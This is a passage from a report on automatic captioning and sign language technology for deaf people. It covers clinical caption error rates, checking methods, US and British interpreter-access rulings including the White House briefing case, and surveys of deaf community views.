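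In *Presentation to the Language Access Advisory Board*, Shaul (2024) raised the question of responsibility with a Colorado state board that advises on access to the legislature. He spoke for the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology, which brings together deaf organisations, universities and interpreters' associations. The coalition and a partner group have four principles for automatic interpreting: users should decide for themselves whether to use it, it should protect their safety and wellbeing, the public should be able to find out how good it is, and companies should answer for errors and harm. Shaul asked whether there were complaint channels, liability laws and accreditation for the technology. He is also chief technology officer of a deaf-owned company that collects sign language data for training AI, so he would benefit commercially if developers consulted deaf people,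 but not if developers abandoned the technology.

### How far patients trusted captions in a clinic

Trust in a tool is well calibrated when people rely on it where it is usually right and check it where it often fails. The pilot by Hughes and colleagues with masked mock doctors shows how hard it is for readers to judge a tool's reliability.

One participant said, "I felt confident nothing important was missed," although the captions had got 13.1 per cent of her doctor's words wrong. Another said that after a few lines she stopped thinking about the captions because "it just worked", and called them more accurate than the ones on her phone. But her captions had the highest error rate of any participant's, with 16.7 per cent of words wrong overall and 22.8 per cent in one of her three appointments. The participant who asked how the system would cope with harder medical terms was a man whose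 captions had the second-lowest error rate, 12.9 per cent.

These are remarks by three people, and they may all have been right. The woman with the worst captions was comparing them with her phone's, which could easily have been worse. The 26 out of 29 ratings that expressed trust include both "completely" and "somewhat", and it is reasonable to trust captions somewhat when 85 per cent of the words are right. The study didn't test what participants had understood. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask patients what the doctor told them and how sure they were, then check whether they were less sure where the captions had been wrong.

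Hughes and colleagues summarise the error rates as 12.7 to 22.8 per cent. For an appointment in which the doctor speaks 3,000 words, or about 20 minutes of continuous speech, that would mean:

3,000 × 0.127 = 381 word errors

3,000 × 0.228 = 684 word errors

The higher figure overstates the errors in a whole appointment of this length, because 22.8 per cent was the worst result in a single short scenario. Across all of a participant's scenarios, error rates ranged from 12.7 to 16.7 per cent, which gives 381 to 501 errors. The lower number is about one error every three seconds.

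A clinic can't learn from the count how many of these errors matter, because "nine" for "five" counts the same as a missing "um". If one error in 100 changed an instruction, the patient would get four to seven false instructions in those 3,000 words; at one in 20, she would get 19 to 34. Romero-Fresco and Fresno reported that about 1 per cent of the errors in one test of automatic television captions were serious, but their assessors counted errors differently and the test did not cover clinical conversations. Hughes and her colleagues did not grade errors by severity, and they call for a measure that would. They also scored only the doctors' speech, so the figures exclude any errors in the patients' answers as the doctors read them.

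The scenarios covered fairly safe topics (back pain, headache and high blood pressure), and seven of the ten participants had used captioning services before. First-time users might trust the captions less or not know what kinds of mistakes to look for.

### Marking doubtful words

Software could mark words that it has probably got wrong, as the Sri Lankan pupils wanted. If 450 of the doctor's 3,000 words were wrong, and the software marked 60 per cent of those along with an equal number of correct words, it would mark 540 words and miss 180 errors. These rates are roughly those of the best hallucination detector in Barański and colleagues' tests, though it flagged whole transcripts rather than single words.

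The patient would then see 540 marked words, or 27 a minute, far too many to ask about. Another 180 wrong words, about one in 14 of the unmarked words, would have no mark. She might trust the unmarked words more because the others had a wavy line. In the MIT tests of automatic cueing, outlining doubtful cues in red did not improve anyone's score.

A clinic could instead single out the words that do the most harm when they are wrong, regardless of the recogniser's confidence score. If the tablet listed every number and drug name at the end of the appointment, the nurse could check a dozen items in a minute and would see "nine days" among them. The list wouldn't reveal a missing "not" or a sentence that never appeared on the screen.

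### Reading the message back

In a read-back, the patient repeats an instruction in her own words. If she says, "So I take my last tablet on the first, nine days before," the nurse hears the mistake even though neither of them noticed it on the screen. Read-back works equally well for an interpreter's errors, costs nothing and doesn't depend on the software.

Having the patient repeat the instructions works only if the nurse asks an open question. If she asks "Did you get all that?", a patient who has read a clear sentence will nod sincerely, even if the captions left something out. The nurse also needs her own list of points to check the answer against, because the patient can't repeat "and call us if you start to bleed" if the captions dropped it.

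The patient's read-back also has to reach the nurse correctly. A deaf patient whose speech is hard to understand may have to type it. If she signs and a phone translates, the read-back passes through a second tool that can also make mistakes. If the caption changed the nurse's "five" to "nine" and the translation changed the patient's "nine" back to "five", the nurse would wrongly think the patient had understood.

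### Captions that both sides can see

When both people can see the captions, as in Hughes and colleagues' pilot, a clinician can check them against what she said. But she has to look at the screen, which takes her eyes off the patient and may turn her face away from a lip-reader. Each caption also appears after she has started her next sentence. The researchers did not compare this arrangement with a screen that only the patient could see, or report how many mistakes the mock doctors corrected. The mock doctors were members of the research team, so they had more reason to watch the captions than a busy nurse would.

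### A human on call

The clinic would do better to decide beforehand which subjects need an interpreter or a human captioner than to start with captions and call someone when they fail. Waiting for a failure relies on someone noticing it, and the patient who read "nine days" would never ask for help. The clinic might use captions for checking in and small talk, and call a human for consent, a diagnosis or any change in medicine.

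Shaul warns that conversations don't divide neatly into low and high stakes. An automatic interpreter used to order lunch, for example, might fail to convey that the customer has a peanut allergy. Google advises keeping its sign-to-text tool to low-stakes communication, but people often don't know at the start of a conversation what will come up. A human interpreter on call is also useful only if one answers within minutes. In practice, that usually means interpreting by video, which has its own problems.

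### The American effective communication rule

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires hospitals, shops, colleges and state and local governments to make communication with disabled people as effective as communication with others, but it leaves the choice of tool fairly open. Which tools are effective depends on how the person communicates, how long and complex the conversation is, and the setting. A written note may be enough when a deaf customer is buying shoes, but not when a doctor is explaining chemotherapy to a deaf patient.

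A public hospital must give "primary consideration" to the aid that the deaf person asks for. A private hospital should consult the person but can choose another method if it is effective. Neither has to provide an aid that would be an undue burden or fundamentally change the service. The rules list real-time captioning as a possible aid and don't distinguish between human and automatic captions, so a hospital may use software if it works for that patient in that conversation. If the software doesn't work, the hospital is still responsible, even if the supplier is at fault.

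In 2024, the US health department issued a regulation that required a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical texts for patients with limited English. The regulation had no matching requirement for automatic captions or sign language translation.

Courts have faced the checking problem too. Cheylla Silva and John Paul Jebian, two deaf patients in Florida, asked hospitals for in-person interpreters and often got a video interpreting machine that froze, blurred or did not start. A lower court rejected their case partly because they couldn't say what they had failed to understand or show that their treatment had suffered. In 2017 a federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a deaf patient can hardly recount a conversation she couldn't hear, and that it was enough that the poor aid hindered her exchange of medical information with the staff.

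People who don't sign have these disputes too. Michael Argenyi, a medical student at Creighton University in Nebraska, asked for CART in lectures and a Cued Speech interpreter for small groups. The university mainly offered him a radio system that sent the lecturer's voice directly to him. He borrowed more than $100,000 to pay for the services himself. In 2013, a jury found that Creighton had discriminated against him, though not intentionally.

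A more recent complaint concerns automated hiring. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado alleged that the software company Intuit had refused a deaf employee's request for human captioning in a recorded video interview for a promotion. She did not get the job and was advised in feedback to practise "active listening". Intuit and HireVue, which supplied the interview platform, rejected the allegations.

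### The White House briefings

The clearest American dispute over whether captions can replace interpreters concerns White House press briefings. A court ordered the first Trump administration to provide ASL interpretation of its COVID-19 briefings. The White House later adopted a wider policy of interpreting briefings, but stopped providing interpreters in January 2025. The National Association of the Deaf wrote to the White House asking for their return, then sued in May with two deaf men, one of whom later withdrew.

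The government argued that captions during the briefings and transcripts afterwards were enough. It also said that the president should not have to "share his platform with ASL interpreters", and that he had an interest in shaping his own image. PBS's *Sign language services intrude on Trump's ability to control his image* reports that government lawyers also said interpreting would be hard to arrange when he took questions spontaneously. At a hearing in July, Judge Amir Ali asked why the government had no evidence that text worked. KEYT quotes him as saying, "How does it help to point to things that may not be adequate?" The government's lawyer answered that the plaintiffs had to show that interpreting was necessary.

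Ali ruled for the association on 4 November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) applies Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by federal agencies and gives disabled people a right to "meaningful access". The ADA's effective communication rule doesn't cover the White House. Derrick Ford, the remaining individual plaintiff, knows little English and had tried to follow the briefings with captions but couldn't understand much. Ali wrote that it was hardly an accommodation to transcribe briefings "into a language that Ford and many NAD members do not know".

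He also rejected the argument about the president's platform. An interpreter can work from another room and appear in a corner of the picture, as the White House had arranged until that January. The government did not claim that this would be difficult or expensive.

The order is narrower than the plaintiffs wanted. The White House must provide a public video feed with a qualified ASL interpreter for announced briefings by the president or the press secretary. Ali did not require a minimum size for the interpreter's picture, interpretation on the feeds sent to television networks, or interpreters for the vice president's events. The government then asked him to exempt briefings announced less than 24 hours ahead, but he refused, according to the National Association of the Deaf's *Update on White House ASL Access* (2025). On 17 November he clarified that the order covers events at which the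 president or press secretary plans to inform the press or take questions, and that the White House must take all reasonable steps to comply.

The decision did not depend on the accuracy of the captions, and perfect captions would have failed Ford in the same way. The ruling is therefore no reason to refuse automatic captions to a hard-of-hearing person who reads English well and asks for them. It is also preliminary and based on evidence that the government did not try to rebut, including the experts' view that fluent English is not widespread among deaf people. If another defendant contested that view, a court would have to look more closely at what each plaintiff can read.

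The government appealed on 7 November 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *National Association of the Deaf v. Trump*, last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no decision.

Only part of the appeal is about captions. The *Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union of the District of Columbia* (2026), which supports the association, sets out the government's three arguments: that Section 504 gives private individuals no right to sue federal agencies, that courts have no general power to enforce it against those agencies, and that the association is unlikely to win on the substance. The government could therefore win without the appeals court deciding whether English text is an adequate substitute for ASL.

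The first two arguments matter well beyond press briefings because they concern who can hold an agency responsible for a bad substitute. The government accepts that the ban on discrimination applies to the White House. In the lower court, it argued that complaints about federal programmes belong under a different law, the Administrative Procedure Act, but also that this law doesn't cover the White House. On that view, deaf viewers would have a right they could not enforce in court. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (2026) and eight other groups told the appeals court that when the body accused of discrimination also controls enforcement, private litigation "is often the only enforcement".

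### A British case

In 2020 the British government held two televised briefings on COVID-19 data with subtitles but no British Sign Language interpreter. Katherine Rowley, a deaf woman who uses the language, sued under the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. In July 2021 England's High Court ruled that the government had discriminated against her, and the judge called providing only subtitles "a failure of inclusion".

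Rowley lost another part of her claim, in which she argued that an interpreter should have stood beside the ministers at the government's other briefings. For those, the government relied on an interpreter whom broadcasters could show on the screen, and the judge found this lawful. Both courts thus accepted technology that changed where the interpreter was, but did not accept text as a replacement for an interpreter for people who needed signing.

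### The case for automation

Both rulings concern governments that could easily have provided an interpreter. But many deaf people must choose between a tool and nothing, particularly those who rely on spoken English and rarely get help from clinics. For these patients, the alternative to captions with one word in seven wrong is lip-reading a masked doctor. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier evidence that captions helped people remember what they were told when they consented to an anaesthetic.

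Captions don't have to be booked, so they are available to a patient whose appointment moves from Tuesday to Monday, or to someone who wants to ask a pharmacist one question. *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which one person complained that interpreters charged exorbitant fees and still weren't always available. Another praised video interpreting because waiting for an in-person interpreter could delay a doctor's appointment. Software is cheap enough to leave running all day, so a deaf employee can follow the small talk before a meeting, which no employer would book an interpreter for.

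Automatic tools also remove a third person from private conversations. A patient can discuss a sexual problem without an interpreter in the room, or argue with her bank without a stranger typing her words. But the company that runs the recogniser may receive the conversation. One participant in the clinical pilot wanted to know "what happens to the transcript and who has access to it". Hughes and colleagues recommend encryption that meets American health privacy law, explicit consent, and an option for patients to delete transcripts or turn off storage. A recogniser that runs entirely on the patient's phone would avoid much of the problem.

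The United States has already accepted full automation in captioned telephone service, which shows people with hearing loss the words of the person at the other end of the line. For years, a human assistant listened to the call and usually captioned it by respeaking. In June 2018 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, allowed providers to caption calls with software alone and receive payment from the national fund for such services. It expected automatic captions to be faster, cheaper and more private. In 2020 it approved the first provider to rely entirely on software. Groups representing deaf and hard-of-hearing people objected that the Commission should have set standards for accuracy and delay first.

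The captioned telephone precedent supports automatic captions, but only weakly supports replacing interpreters. People who use captioned telephones speak for themselves, read English and often hear part of the call, which lets them compare the text with the voice. The software replaced a human captioner, who didn't have to translate between languages. The person at the other end still can't check the captions for errors, because they can't see them and may not know they exist.

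### What deaf organisations and individuals ask for

Deaf organisations generally want both captions and signing. The National Association of the Deaf says in *Federal Court Orders White House to Restore ASL Interpreters* (2025) that ASL and accurate captions are both essential and that text alone can't replace signing. In 2018, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters took a similar position on artificial signers, accepting them for fixed announcements that deaf people have helped to prepare, such as those at a railway station, but not as a substitute for interpreters in live conversation.

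Shaul's coalition wants developers to involve deaf people from the start and to use technology to support human work instead of automating it. He now avoids the term "end users" because it makes deaf people sound like the last step in the design. Testing with a wide range of signers would also catch mistakes that developers can't foresee. In Maine, for example, the sign for Portland means "purple" to signers elsewhere.

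Individuals disagree more than the organisations' statements suggest. Between June 2024 and May 2025, Atwell and colleagues surveyed 42 people (21 deaf, 12 hard of hearing and nine hearing) from several continents about sign language technology.

| | Deaf | Hard of hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language technology should be developed | 62% | 67% | 89% |
| It should not | 5% | 0% | 11% |
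| Other answer, often "it depends" | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Concerned about poor performance | 52% | 25% | – |

The most common worries were about control as much as accuracy. Twenty-eight of the 42 respondents worried that hearing people would make the money, and the same number worried that few deaf people were leading or contributing. One respondent feared that hearing people would become less willing to meet deaf people's language needs because they would think "there's an app for that".

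Experience with automatic captions led respondents to opposite conclusions about sign language technology. "ASR has changed my life," wrote one, who described captions as imperfect but available anywhere and expected machine signing to develop in the same way. Another had no experience of sign language technology but had seen how inaccurate captions were, and wrote, "I don't trust any sign language tech." But the first respondent also said that video interpreting in hospitals had reduced access for friends, one of whom had cancer and had to watch the screen while in extreme pain.

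The survey is too small to show how common any of these views is. Each deaf respondent counts for almost five percentage points, so a difference of one or two points means nothing. All its authors are hearing, as they acknowledge. People had to answer in writing, which probably kept out some of the signers with the most to lose if text replaces interpreters. Most answers also predate Google's sign-to-text release by more than a year, so they are judgements about what such tools might do.

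In Butler and colleagues' survey at Rochester, 16 of the 25 students who answered agreed to rely on automatic captions alone. A college could cite this result as a reason to drop its interpreters, but those 16 students can't consent for the other nine.
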